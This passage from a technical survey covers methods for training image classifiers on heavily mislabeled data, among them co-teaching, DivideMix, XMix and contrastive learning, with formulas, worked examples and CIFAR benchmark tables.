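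With a much smaller network, the three CIFAR-10 scores were 42, 44 and 46 percent. The small network memorized far less even without selection, so selection had less damage to prevent.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, start two networks from different random weights and train both only on examples where their predictions differ. This selection uses neither the loss nor the label, so if label errors are random, the share of wrong labels among the selected examples should stay constant instead of growing as it does in ordinary training.

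They bounded the expected number of updates for a linear two-class classifier whose labels flip at a constant rate $\mu$ below one half. The bound grows as $1/(1-2\mu)^2$, so it is 25 times as high at a flip rate of 40 percent as with clean labels. But a limited number of updates doesn't guarantee a good classifier. They constructed a clean dataset on which two randomly initialized classifiers very probably stop updating with an error of at least one eighth.

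Han and colleagues found that the examples Decoupling chose were no cleaner than the training set as a whole, so when the noise is heavy, too many of the chosen labels are still wrong.

### Co-teaching, step by step

Co-teaching combines small-loss selection with a pair of networks. Han and colleagues start the two networks from different random weights and repeat these steps for each mini-batch:

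1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest loss, up to a fraction $R(T)$ of the batch.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

The fraction depends on the epoch $T$:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right).$$

Han and colleagues set $T_k$ to 10 and $\tau$ to the true noise rate. The networks train on nearly all the data at first, while they are still learning shared patterns. By epoch 10, they drop a share of each batch equal to the share of labels the experimenters corrupted.

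In a mini-batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images at 80 percent exclusive noise, about 26 labels are correct. After five epochs each network keeps 60 percent of the batch, or 77 images, and after ten it keeps 20 percent, or 26. A random selection of 26 would include about 5 correctly labeled images, while a selection that was 80 percent accurate would include about 21.

Even a perfect ranking would average only about 24 correct labels among the 26 selected examples, because the number of correct labels per batch varies with a standard deviation of 4.5. Selecting 26 examples from a batch with only 20 correct labels, for instance, lets in 6 wrong ones. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticizes fixed drop rates for ignoring this variation.

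The exchange in step 3 is meant to slow the build-up of errors. When a single network picks a mislabeled image of a car, it trains on that label, its loss on the image falls, and it becomes more likely to pick the image again. In co-teaching, the image goes to the second network, which has different weights and may still have a high loss on it. The first network trains on the image only if the second one picks it too, so the mistake can still spread, but it has to pass through both networks. Han and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

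### How much the exchange adds

These CIFAR-10 scores come from Han and colleagues, who trained a nine-layer network under exclusive symmetric noise and averaged the scores over the last ten epochs. They ran MentorNet in its self-paced form, without clean labels.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Pair flipping 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.3 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| Decoupling | 80.4 | 51.5 | 48.8 |
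| MentorNet, self-paced | 80.8 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| Co-teaching | 82.3 | 74.0 | 72.6 |

Self-paced MentorNet is roughly co-teaching with one network, so the difference between their results estimates how much the exchange between networks adds. Under 50 percent symmetric noise, selection by one network gains 22 points over standard training, and the exchange adds only 3 more. Under pair flipping, selection gains 9 points and the exchange adds more than 14.

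Selection is weaker under pair flipping because the wrong labels are consistent. If 45 percent of the cats are labeled "dog", the gradients from those cats also add up, and the network learns the wrong label almost as easily as the right one. Why a second network helps so much there is less clear, since both networks are trained on the same misleading pattern. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where co-teaching reached 34.8 percent accuracy under pair flipping and standard training reached 32.0.

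F-correction, which estimates the noise transition matrix and adjusts the loss to match, beat co-teaching at low noise, scoring 84.6 percent on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent symmetric noise. But its accuracy fell to 6.6 percent under pair flipping, presumably because it estimated the matrix badly.

Later work casts doubt on whether the exchange of examples explains co-teaching's gains. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) showed that the two networks become more alike as training goes on, until co-teaching works much like self-paced MentorNet. To counter this, the paper proposed Co-teaching+, which borrows from Decoupling. The networks first discard every example on which they agree, then pick low-loss examples from the rest and exchange them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, Co-teaching+ reached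 41.2 percent accuracy at 50 percent symmetric noise, compared with 37.1 percent for co-teaching. Under pair flipping it did slightly worse than co-teaching, with 26.5 percent against 27.4 percent.

*Combating noisy labels by agreement* (2020) takes the opposite approach and adds a term to the loss that rewards the networks for agreeing. This method, JoCoR, also beat co-teaching. One ablation removed both the agreement term and the exchange of examples, and selected examples only by the networks' combined loss. Its accuracy was about the same as co-teaching's, and a larger share of the labels it selected was correct. Two networks may therefore help mainly because their combined loss identifies clean examples better than one network's loss does, whether or not they swap examples.

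### What happens at 80 and 90 percent

Han and colleagues tested noise rates only up to 50 percent. The most useful figures for higher rates come from Li and colleagues, who re-ran Co-teaching+ with the same 18-layer network and inclusive noise as their other baselines.

| Dataset and noise rate | Standard, best | Standard, last | Co-teaching+, best | Co-teaching+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
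| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 47.9 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9 | 8.8 | 27.9 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.1 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 |

At 50 percent noise, Co-teaching+ nearly eliminates the decline in accuracy after the best epoch. At 80 percent, accuracy falls 22 points between the best and last epochs, so the networks are memorizing wrong labels despite the selection. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy is only about 5 points above that of standard training at both 80 and 90 percent noise, so someone who could stop standard training at the right moment would get most of the benefit.

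One cause is that few correct labels remain, and selection can't add any. At 90 percent inclusive noise, a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 24 correct labels. If $\tau$ equals the nominal rate, co-teaching keeps 13 images, so even a perfect ranking discards 11 correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-100, the batch has about 14 correct labels for 100 classes, so most classes have none. The network also learns nothing from the other 115 images, although most of them are good pictures of the dataset's classes.

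Ranking examples by loss also gets harder as noise increases. A network that recognizes every dog but has not memorized any labels gives probabilities that match the label frequencies. At 50 percent inclusive noise on CIFAR-10, it gives "dog" 55 percent and each wrong class 5 percent, so the loss on a wrong label is 2.4 higher than on a right one. At 90 percent noise, the probabilities are 19 and 9 percent, and the gap shrinks to 0.7. Ordinary variation between images can easily hide a gap that small. A poor ranking then puts more wrong labels into the next round of training, which makes the next ranking worse.

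In *Jump-teaching*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this feedback on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent label noise. Accuracy fell sharply when they applied the selection at every step, and was highest when they applied it only half the time. In the same setting, having two networks exchange examples was only slightly better than having one network select its own.

Published scores for these methods vary widely from one re-run to another. Ji and colleagues report 22.3 percent for Co-teaching+ at 80 percent noise on CIFAR-10. That is half of Li and colleagues' last-epoch figure and below the 27.3 percent for standard training. For co-teaching at a nominal 50 percent noise, Ji and colleagues report 67.3 percent and Pan and colleagues report 87.6 percent. Pan and colleagues chose the epoch using a held-out tenth of the training set, so their figure benefits from early stopping.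 Co-teaching's weakness at high noise is well established, though its exact score remains uncertain.

### The noise rate as an input

Co-teaching needs to know how many examples to drop, and Han and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. In practice nobody knows this rate, though they suggest estimating it from a validation set. They tested how much it matters on MNIST by setting $\tau$ to various multiples of the true rate:

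| Noise | 0.5 × true rate | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| Symmetric 50% | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| Pair flipping 45% | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

Setting the estimated noise rate to the true rate never gave the best accuracy. Setting it a quarter higher, so that more examples were dropped, raised accuracy by 7 points at 50 percent symmetric noise and by 10 points under pair flipping, probably because the extra examples dropped were disproportionately mislabeled. Accuracy fell sharply when the estimate was too low, and also when it was 50 percent too high at the two higher noise rates.

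There is much less room for error at the headline rates. At 80 percent noise, a setting 25 percent too high drops every example and training stops. At 90 percent, lowering $\tau$ by only five percentage points increases the number of images kept from 13 to 19 per batch. (With inclusive noise, the nominal rate already overstates the share of wrong labels.)

Yu and colleagues expected estimates of the noise rate $\tau$ to be unreliable on real data, so on real datasets they made Co-teaching+ drop more examples as training continued. By the end of training, it keeps a fraction $1-2\tau$ of the candidates. This fraction is 20 percent when $\tau$ is 40 percent but reaches zero when $\tau$ is 50 percent or more, so the schedule can't help at the highest noise rates.

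### Selecting without a noise rate

Several recent methods avoid needing to know the noise rate by replacing the ranking of losses with another signal. The loss itself may also be unreliable. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose weights stayed fixed. The loss distributions for clean and noisy labels overlapped by 53 to 61 percent, and the overlap grew with the noise. With equal numbers of clean and noisy labels, a 61 percent overlap still allows the best loss-based rule to sort about 70 percent of them correctly, but it leaves many mistakes that later training can build on.

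Some correctly labeled images also have a high loss because they are hard to recognize. A strict loss threshold discards these images, but loosening it admits more wrong labels. Pan and colleagues therefore track the gap between the network's probability for an image's given label and its probability for each other class during training, and use a statistical test to check whether each gap trends upward. If all the gaps are rising, they keep the image even when its loss is high.

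They combined this rule with a selector that separates high losses from low ones by fitting two bell curves. On CIFAR-100, the selector then found 82 percent of the correct labels, up from 69 percent, averaged over four kinds of noise. Test accuracy rose by 3.6 points under 40 percent class-conditional noise and by 1.2 points under 50 percent symmetric noise. Those were the highest rates they tried, so the method's value at 80 or 90 percent noise is unknown.

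*ChronoSelect* (2025) also uses training history. It stores a compact summary of each example's past predictions and sorts the examples into three groups instead of two, because ambiguous images near the boundary between classes are easy to mistake for mislabeled ones. It doesn't need a threshold or an estimate of the noise rate.

Ji and colleagues' method, Jump-teaching, uses one network and works at 80 percent label noise. It decides whether to train on an example using a selection made in an earlier epoch. Ji and colleagues had noticed that one network's selections in different epochs overlapped less than those of two networks trained side by side, so an earlier version of the same network can take the place of the second network.

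Jump-teaching judges whether a label is clean without comparing the example to others. It gives each class a binary code, with any two codes differing in half their bits, and trains an extra output layer to predict the code. If the network predicts the code for "dog" but the label is "car", about half the bits match and half don't, so the losses on the individual bits are very uneven. Jump-teaching accepts a label if this unevenness is below a fixed threshold or if the main classifier predicts the same class.

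At 80 percent inclusive noise, Jump-teaching scored 84.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 40.0 percent on CIFAR-100, while Co-teaching scored 28.1 and 7.5 percent. The experiment still made some use of the noise rate, because Ji and colleagues changed the weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, for CIFAR-100 at 50 and 80 percent noise.

*CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) moves further from selection. After a warm-up on the given labels, one network learns from the two classes that its partner ranks as most likely for each image. The partner learns which classes the image probably does not belong to. On CIFAR-100 at 80 percent symmetric noise, this method scored 41.0 percent, against 15.2 for co-teaching. Using two candidate classes worked best on a hundred-class problem, but in a yes-or-no task it would not rule out either answer.

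Jump-teaching shows that selection methods need not collapse at 80 percent label noise, as co-teaching does. Jump-teaching still falls short of DivideMix, which reached 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.6 percent on CIFAR-100 at the last epoch with the same type of network and noise. According to *GAMR* (2026), recent methods such as DivideMix have moved from discarding rejected examples to reusing them as unlabeled data.

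## Dividing the data and relabeling it: DivideMix and semi-supervised methods

Small-loss selection discards both the suspect labels and their images. DivideMix and similar methods keep the images and replace those labels with the network's own predictions, called pseudo-labels.

This turns the problem into semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled images help because images of the same class tend to look alike. If the network groups dogs together by appearance, a few labels are enough to identify the group. *SemiNLL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of this approach, in which any rule for selecting probably clean examples can supply the labeled set and any semi-supervised method can then train on the result.

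DivideMix uses a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, which David Berthelot and colleagues published in 2019. MixMatch trains the network to make the same prediction for an image after a small change, such as a crop or a mirror flip, and to assign most of the probability to one class on unlabeled images. It also uses MixUp, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.

### How DivideMix works

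Li and colleagues start two 18-layer networks, A and B, from different random weights. They first train both on all the given labels with ordinary cross-entropy. This warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, which is too short for the networks to memorize many wrong labels. Under class-conditional noise, the networks become overconfident even during the warm-up, which leaves most losses near zero, so the method adds a penalty on confident predictions for that type of noise.

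After the warm-up, each epoch trains the two networks in turn. These are the steps for network A:

1. Network B computes its loss $\ell_i$ on every training example.
2. A standard fitting procedure describes all these losses as a mixture of two bell curves. The clean probability $w_i$ is the probability that the loss of example $i$ came from the lower curve.
3. Examples with $w_i$ of at least $\tau$ keep their labels. The others lose theirs. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, or 0.6 at 90 percent noise.
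4. For each trusted example, A averages its own predictions over two randomly altered copies of the image and blends the result $p$ with the given label $y$.
5. For each distrusted example, A and B both predict on two altered copies, and the average of the four predictions becomes the pseudo-label.
6. Sharpening makes both kinds of label more decisive.
7. MixMatch blends random pairs of examples, and A updates its weights on the blends.

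B then trains in the same way on the division that A's losses produce. At test time the two networks average their predictions.

The clean probability in step 2 is

$$w_i = \frac{a_1\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)}{a_1\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + a_2\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)},$$

where $N$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of the two curves, and $\mu_1$ is the smaller mean. Step 4, label refinement, computes

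$$\bar y = w\,y + (1-w)\,p,$$

and sharpening raises each class probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, the value Li and colleagues used, that means squaring. For the blend in step 7, the computer draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, sets $\lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, and forms

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda' y_1 + (1-\lambda')y_2.$$

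Because $\lambda'$ is at least one half, $x_1$ always supplies the larger part of the blend.

### Two images, with numbers

Suppose the lower curve has a mean loss of 1.0 and covers 30 percent of the examples, the upper curve has a mean loss of 2.5 and covers the other 70 percent, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the example short, assume A and B predict probabilities for only three classes.

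The first image is a dog with the correct label. B gives "dog" a probability of only 25 percent, so the loss is 1.39 and $w$ is 0.79, and DivideMix keeps the label. The second image is a cat labeled "car". B gives "car" a probability of 10 percent, so the loss is 2.30 and $w$ is 0.02, and DivideMix discards the label.

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted dog: given label | 100 | 0 | 0 |
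| A's average prediction | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Refined label | 89.5 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| After sharpening | 99.1 | 0.9 | <0.1 |
| Distrusted cat: A's average prediction | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B's average prediction | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| After sharpening | 19.6 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| Blend of 70% dog image, 30% cat image | 75.2 | 24.1 | 0.7 |

A then trains on a blend of the two images, with the label in the last row. The trusted dog image makes up the larger part, so the blend counts as labeled and the loss is cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_X$. If the cat image had made up the larger part, the loss would have been a squared error, $\mathcal{L}_U$. Squared error limits the damage from a bad pseudo-label because the squared distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

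Refinement softens a trusted label but can't change which class it favors. At 90 percent noise, $w$ is at least 0.6 for every trusted example, so the given label makes up at least 60 percent of the refined label, and sharpening raises that to at least 69 percent. If the cat labeled "car" had been put in the trusted set, A would have trained towards "car" even if both networks had predicted "cat". This would have continued until B's loss on the image was high enough to move it to the other set.

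The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_X + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_U + \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{\bar p_c},$$

where $\lambda_u$ sets the weight of the distrusted images, $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that A gives to class $c$ over the mini-batch. The last term is the class-balance penalty. It is zero when the average prediction is uniform, and with ten classes it reaches 1.85 if A puts 91 percent on one class and 1 percent on each of the others. Without it, a network under heavy noise could lower its loss by answering "dog" to everything, which is both consistent and confident.

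### Results at 80 and 90 percent noise

The direct predecessor of DivideMix is M-correction, the method that Arazo and colleagues introduced in 2019. It also fits two curves to the losses and blends each label with the network's prediction, and it also uses MixUp. But it trains one network, keeps every label in play and uses beta distributions, a more restrictive family that Li and colleagues found too flat and unable to cope with class-conditional noise. These are the best accuracies from Li and colleagues' tests with inclusive symmetric noise:

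| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.9 | 42.7 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| MixUp alone | 71.6 | 52.2 | 30.8 | 14.6 |
| M-correction | 86.8 | 69.1 | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 76.0 | 60.2 | 31.5 |

DivideMix loses at most 0.6 points between its best and last epochs in these four settings, so it largely avoids the memorization that ruins ordinary training. M-correction is almost as stable, except on CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, where it drops from 24.3 to 20.5.

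Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. At 90 percent noise, the best accuracies were:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 76.0 | 31.5 |
| Two networks in training, one at test time | 75.5 | 29.9 |
| One network throughout (no co-training) | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| No label refinement | 73.7 | 26.9 |
| No augmentation | 73.9 | 26.9 |
| "Divide and MixMatch" | 70.1 | 25.0 |

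"Divide and MixMatch," the plain version, has one network divide the data by its own losses and run the original MixMatch. It scores 27 points above ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and slightly beats M-correction on both datasets. Most of the gain therefore comes from treating distrusted examples as unlabeled, and DivideMix's other additions together contribute about 6 points. Each adds at most 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Label refinement matters more under 40 percent class-conditional noise, where removing it lowers accuracy by 5.7 points.

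DivideMix's division of the data is surprisingly poor at 90 percent noise. In *XMix*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the labels DivideMix classifies as clean on CIFAR-10 are correct (precision) and what share of the correct labels it finds (recall). At 80 percent noise, precision was 80.3 percent and recall was 52.7 percent. At 90 percent noise, precision fell to 38.6 percent while recall rose to 77.0 percent.

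At 80 percent noise, the set of images that DivideMix treats as clean has about 7,400 correct labels and 1,800 wrong ones. At 90 percent, it has about 7,300 correct labels and 11,600 wrong ones. This set is still much better than the full training set. If its errors are spread evenly, the true class is nearly six times as common as any one wrong class, compared with twice as common before the division. DivideMix can learn from a mostly wrong "clean" set because the true class is still the most common label, which is also why ordinary training can learn from 90 percent noise at all.

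### What DivideMix uses besides noisy labels

Li and colleagues chose $\lambda_u$ from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using a small validation set, and they don't specify whether its labels were clean. If they were, choosing among four values gave the network at most two bits of clean information. But the value varied widely. On CIFAR-10 it was 25 at 80 percent noise and 50 at 90 percent, and on CIFAR-100 it was 150 at both rates. It was zero for CIFAR-10 at 20 percent noise and for two collections of real web images, so in those cases the distrusted images entered training only as the smaller part of a blend. Someone also has to choose the separate threshold for 90 percent noise with the noise level in mind.

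Tuning probably doesn't require clean validation labels. In *Two Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tuned Robust LR, a successor to DivideMix, on 5,000 examples drawn from the noisy training set, and it reached 92.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise. They still needed separate settings for light and heavy noise.

The class-balance penalty adds a different kind of information, the assumption that every class is equally common. This is exactly true of CIFAR, whose makers included the same number of images in each class. Chen and colleagues gave the penalty five times as much weight in their heavy-noise settings as in their light-noise ones. On a task where 5 percent of the answers are "yes", the same penalty would push the network towards predicting "yes" half the time. A user could replace the uniform target with the real class frequencies, but would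 have to know them, and they are hard to estimate from labels that are mostly wrong.

Augmentation may be the largest source of information from outside the labels. A programmer who tells the network that a mirrored dog is still a dog gives it correct information about the labels of 50,000 images. The programmer has to know the task, because turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Robust LR uses gentle crops and flips when it computes losses and pseudo-labels, but trains on strongly altered images, with shifted colours, distorted shapes and blanked-out squares. Without the strong alterations, its accuracy at 90 percent noise fell from 92.8 percent to 48.7 at the best epoch and 24.3 at the last. AugDesc, an earlier method with the same augmentations, reached 89.6 percent, compared with 76.0 for DivideMix. For a task such as judging whether an argument is sound, nobody has a comparable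 list of changes that are sure to preserve the answer.

### How a network confirms its own mistakes

A network that trains on its own predictions can become more confident without any new evidence. Suppose it assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 55 percent for "cat" and 45 percent for "dog". Sharpening with $T = 0.5$ raises "cat" to 60 percent. If the network learns to match that target and the process repeats, its confidence in "cat" rises to 69, then 83, then 96 percent. Researchers call this confirmation bias, and it also affects the division of the data, much as it affects small-loss selection.

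Chen and colleagues found this in DivideMix on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise. In every epoch, they compared the network's prediction for each training image with the given label and the true class. Predictions rarely matched a wrong label, but for a large share of the images throughout training, the network predicted a class that was neither the wrong label nor the true class. At this noise rate, DivideMix's own mistakes are a bigger problem than the mistakes in its training labels.

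As in co-teaching, two networks can slow this down if they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues keep the networks different by giving them different starting weights, batches and divisions of the data. But the networks have the same architecture, train on the same images and labels, and produce the pseudo-labels together, so an error they share ends up in the pseudo-labels.

How much a second network helps depends on the method and the noise level. Removing it from DivideMix lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise by 1.7 points, half a point of which comes from no longer averaging two predictions at test time. Removing it from Robust LR lowers accuracy by 10 points at 90 percent noise but has almost no effect at 80 percent.

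Wang and colleagues tried a different remedy, repeating the division for every mini-batch. DivideMix divides the data once per epoch, so a bad division can harm training for hundreds of steps. At 80 percent symmetric noise, their method reached 91.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.1 on CIFAR-100, against 89.3 and 43.3 for their own run of the original DivideMix. Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from a weak re-run, since Li and colleagues had reported 60.2 for the original. Wang and colleagues also combined the same division with another pseudo-labeling method and a single network. This version reached 91.8 and 60.0, so a second network is evidently not necessary at 80 percent noise.

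Robust LR reduces the problem by applying the refinement formula to every image, so even a distrusted label keeps a small weight in the target. When Chen and colleagues replaced this with an all-or-nothing choice between the given label and the pseudo-label, best accuracy at 90 percent noise fell from 92.8 to 73.8 percent and last accuracy fell to 23.9 percent. In some rounds the two-curve fit had failed and classed more than 95 percent of the examples as probably clean. The researchers note that further tuning can stabilize the all-or-nothing version, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of keeping the labels.

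### Relabeling methods without a clean subset

Later methods have closed most of the gap at 90 percent noise on CIFAR-10. ProMix (2023) adds examples to the trusted set when their given labels match the network's confident predictions. CrossSplit (2023) splits the training data to limit memorization, and PLReMix (2025) adds contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar images similar internal representations. None of these methods uses a clean subset. Neither does XMix (July 2026), but it measures similarity with DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabeled images.

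XMix can be added to an existing method. For every trusted example, it finds the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and adds those with the same label to the trusted set. It uses twenty images instead of ten for the class with the fewest trusted examples. This addresses a weakness of DivideMix, whose trusted set at 90 percent noise contains many examples of some classes and very few of others. XMix also averages predictions over similar images to make its pseudo-labels.

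Adding this to DivideMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise from 76.0 to 91.2 percent. Most of the gain came from the larger and more balanced trusted set, since without it accuracy was 82.3 percent. Yet the precision of that set fell from 38.6 to 25.6 percent, while recall rose to 99.2 percent. By those figures, XMix's trusted set contains nearly three quarters of the training data, most of it mislabeled. Since accuracy still rose, covering all the classes seems to matter more here than keeping out wrong labels.

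The strongest version builds on ProMix. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested it beyond the usual benchmark, at noise rates of 92, 95 and 98 percent. It scored 93.9, 92.7 and 56.5 percent on CIFAR-10, while DivideMix scored 57.6, 51.3 and 17.2 percent. They describe the noise as flipping labels to other classes, but their formula is the inclusive one, which can also assign the true class. At 98 percent, about 590 of the 5,000 dogs therefore have the label "dog" and about 490 have each wrong label, a margin of 2 percentage points.

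XMix does get some clean information indirectly. It sets its thresholds by estimating the noise rate from how often similar images share a label, and Li, Lu and colleagues calibrated this estimate on versions of CIFAR-10 with known noise. This helps slightly, since the estimate only has to place a dataset in one of a few broad ranges, such as "high" or "extreme".

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, from January 2026, relabels images without training a second network. Its pseudo-labels come from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average, moved 1 percent of the way toward the current weights at each step. On CIFAR-100 at 80 percent noise, this method scored 43.5 percent and UNICON, an earlier contrastive method, scored 31.5, both with a small seven-layer network. UNICON has scored 63.9 with an 18-layer network at the same nominal noise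 rate, so the 43.5 isn't comparable with the scores above.

*Directional Label Diffusion Model for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also corrects labels by looking at similar images. The method alters each image in two ways and compares the labels of the images closest to each version. If both sets of neighbors agree with the given label, it stays. If they agree on another class, that class replaces it, and if they disagree with each other, the image gets a mixture of labels. A second model then learns to produce the corrected label by refining a random guess in five steps. The main tests used instance-dependent noise of up to 60 percent, and the results depended heavily on the network that measured similarity. On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent noise, accuracy was 55.7 percent with features from a standard residual network and 69.6 percent with features from a large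 pretrained one.

### Relabeling methods with a clean subset

Images with known classes allow a more direct test of a label, which is to check whether training on it improves predictions on those images. *L2B* (2022) uses this test to decide how much weight to give each example's original label and its pseudo-label. The method assumes a small clean validation set, although the paper notes that pseudo-labeled training images could be used instead.

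*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) uses 1,000 clean images in a similar way. Its method, HRP, takes a trial training step and calculates whether more weight on the given label, or on the pseudo-label, would lower the loss on the clean images. HRP weights the two labels separately and can ignore both, whereas the weights in DivideMix's refinement formula always add up to 1, so at least one label gets substantial weight even when both are wrong.

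At 90 percent noise, that caution nearly stopped the network from learning, because the average weight fell to the minimum that Mao and colleagues allowed. HRP scored 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10, while UNICON scored 89.4 percent in the same comparison without using clean images.

The table gives published scores under symmetric noise. The Robust LR scores come from Chen and colleagues, those for HRP from Mao and colleagues, and the rest from Li, Lu and colleagues.

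| Method | Extra information | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix (2020) | None | 93.2 | 76.0 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| Robust LR (2023) | None | 94.3 | 92.8 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| CrossSplit (2023) | None | 95.4 | 91.3 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| ProMix (2023) | None | 95.5 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 42.9 |
| PLReMix (2025) | None | 95.1 | 92.7 | 68.8 | 50.2 |
| XMix with ProMix (2026) | Pretrained network | 96.3 | 95.9 | 75.2 | 68.0 |
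| L2B (2022) | Clean validation set | 94.8 | 94.4 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| HRP (2026) | 1,000 clean images | 94.4 | 88.2 | – | – |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. For CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise, Mao and colleagues list ProMix at 76.6 percent and L2B at 76.2, each more than 16 points below its figure here. Different noise conventions can't explain the gap, because their ordinary training reached 48.5 percent, which would be impossible with exclusive noise at this rate. Progress since DivideMix is still clear. On CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, the best score without extra information has risen from 31.5 to 52.4 percent, and a pretrained network adds another 16 points.

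Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, set aside 5,000 correctly labeled CIFAR images to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. They use these images to train a small correction network that recovers the true class from an image's features and its noisy label. The clean images have no noisy labels, so an extra output on the main classifier learns to imitate the errors in the training set and generates noisy labels for them.

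The correction network relabels the training set every few epochs. Lin and colleagues blend the newest labels with all the earlier versions, in the proportions that work best on held-out clean images. Blending helps most when clean images are scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent symmetric noise and only 1,000 clean images, it reached 43.5 percent accuracy, compared with 21.5 percent for the newest labels alone.

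Lin and colleagues tested noise rates only up to 60 percent. At that rate of symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, they reached 85.5 percent accuracy, below the 94.3 percent that DivideMix reached at the same nominal rate with two networks and three times as many epochs. The clean images mattered more under class-conditional noise. At 60 percent, a method can no longer identify the affected classes from noisy labels alone, but Lin and colleagues reached 93.1 percent, slightly more than at 40 percent noise.

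## Features learned without labels

A network trained from scratch uses the noisy labels to learn which visual patterns separate one kind of image from another and which kind is called "dog". Learning the patterns takes far more information than learning the names, and at 90 percent noise the labels are a poor source of it. Label noise leaves the images intact, so several methods learn the patterns from the images alone and use the noisy labels mainly to supply the names.

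### How contrastive learning groups images

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Most of the methods below use SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020. For each image in a batch, a program makes two copies with random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers, its features. A batch of $B$ images gives $2B$ copies. Karim, Rizve and colleagues (2022), in *UNICON*, write the loss for copies $i$ and $j$ of one image as

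$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_{b \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_b)/\kappa)},$$

where $z_i$ is the feature list of copy $i$, sim is a similarity score of at most 1, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Take a batch of two images with $\kappa = 0.5$. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to both copies of the other image, the loss is 0.34. If it is equally similar to all three, the loss is 1.10.

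This formula pushes apart any two pictures of dogs in the same batch, because they are different pictures, and nothing in it pulls them together. Pictures of dogs still end up close to each other, probably because a network that must recognize a picture after cropping and recolouring has to rely on shapes and textures, which dogs have in common.

Huang, Zhang and Shan (2023), in *Twin Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured how well features learned without labels match the CIFAR classes. They classified each image by the clean labels of its 200 nearest neighbors. Accuracy was 86.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 53.8 percent on CIFAR-100.

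Contrastive learning can also use labels by treating all images with the same label as copies of each other. This gives better features when the labels are clean, but *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) notes that the method is vulnerable to wrong labels.

### Naming a group by vote

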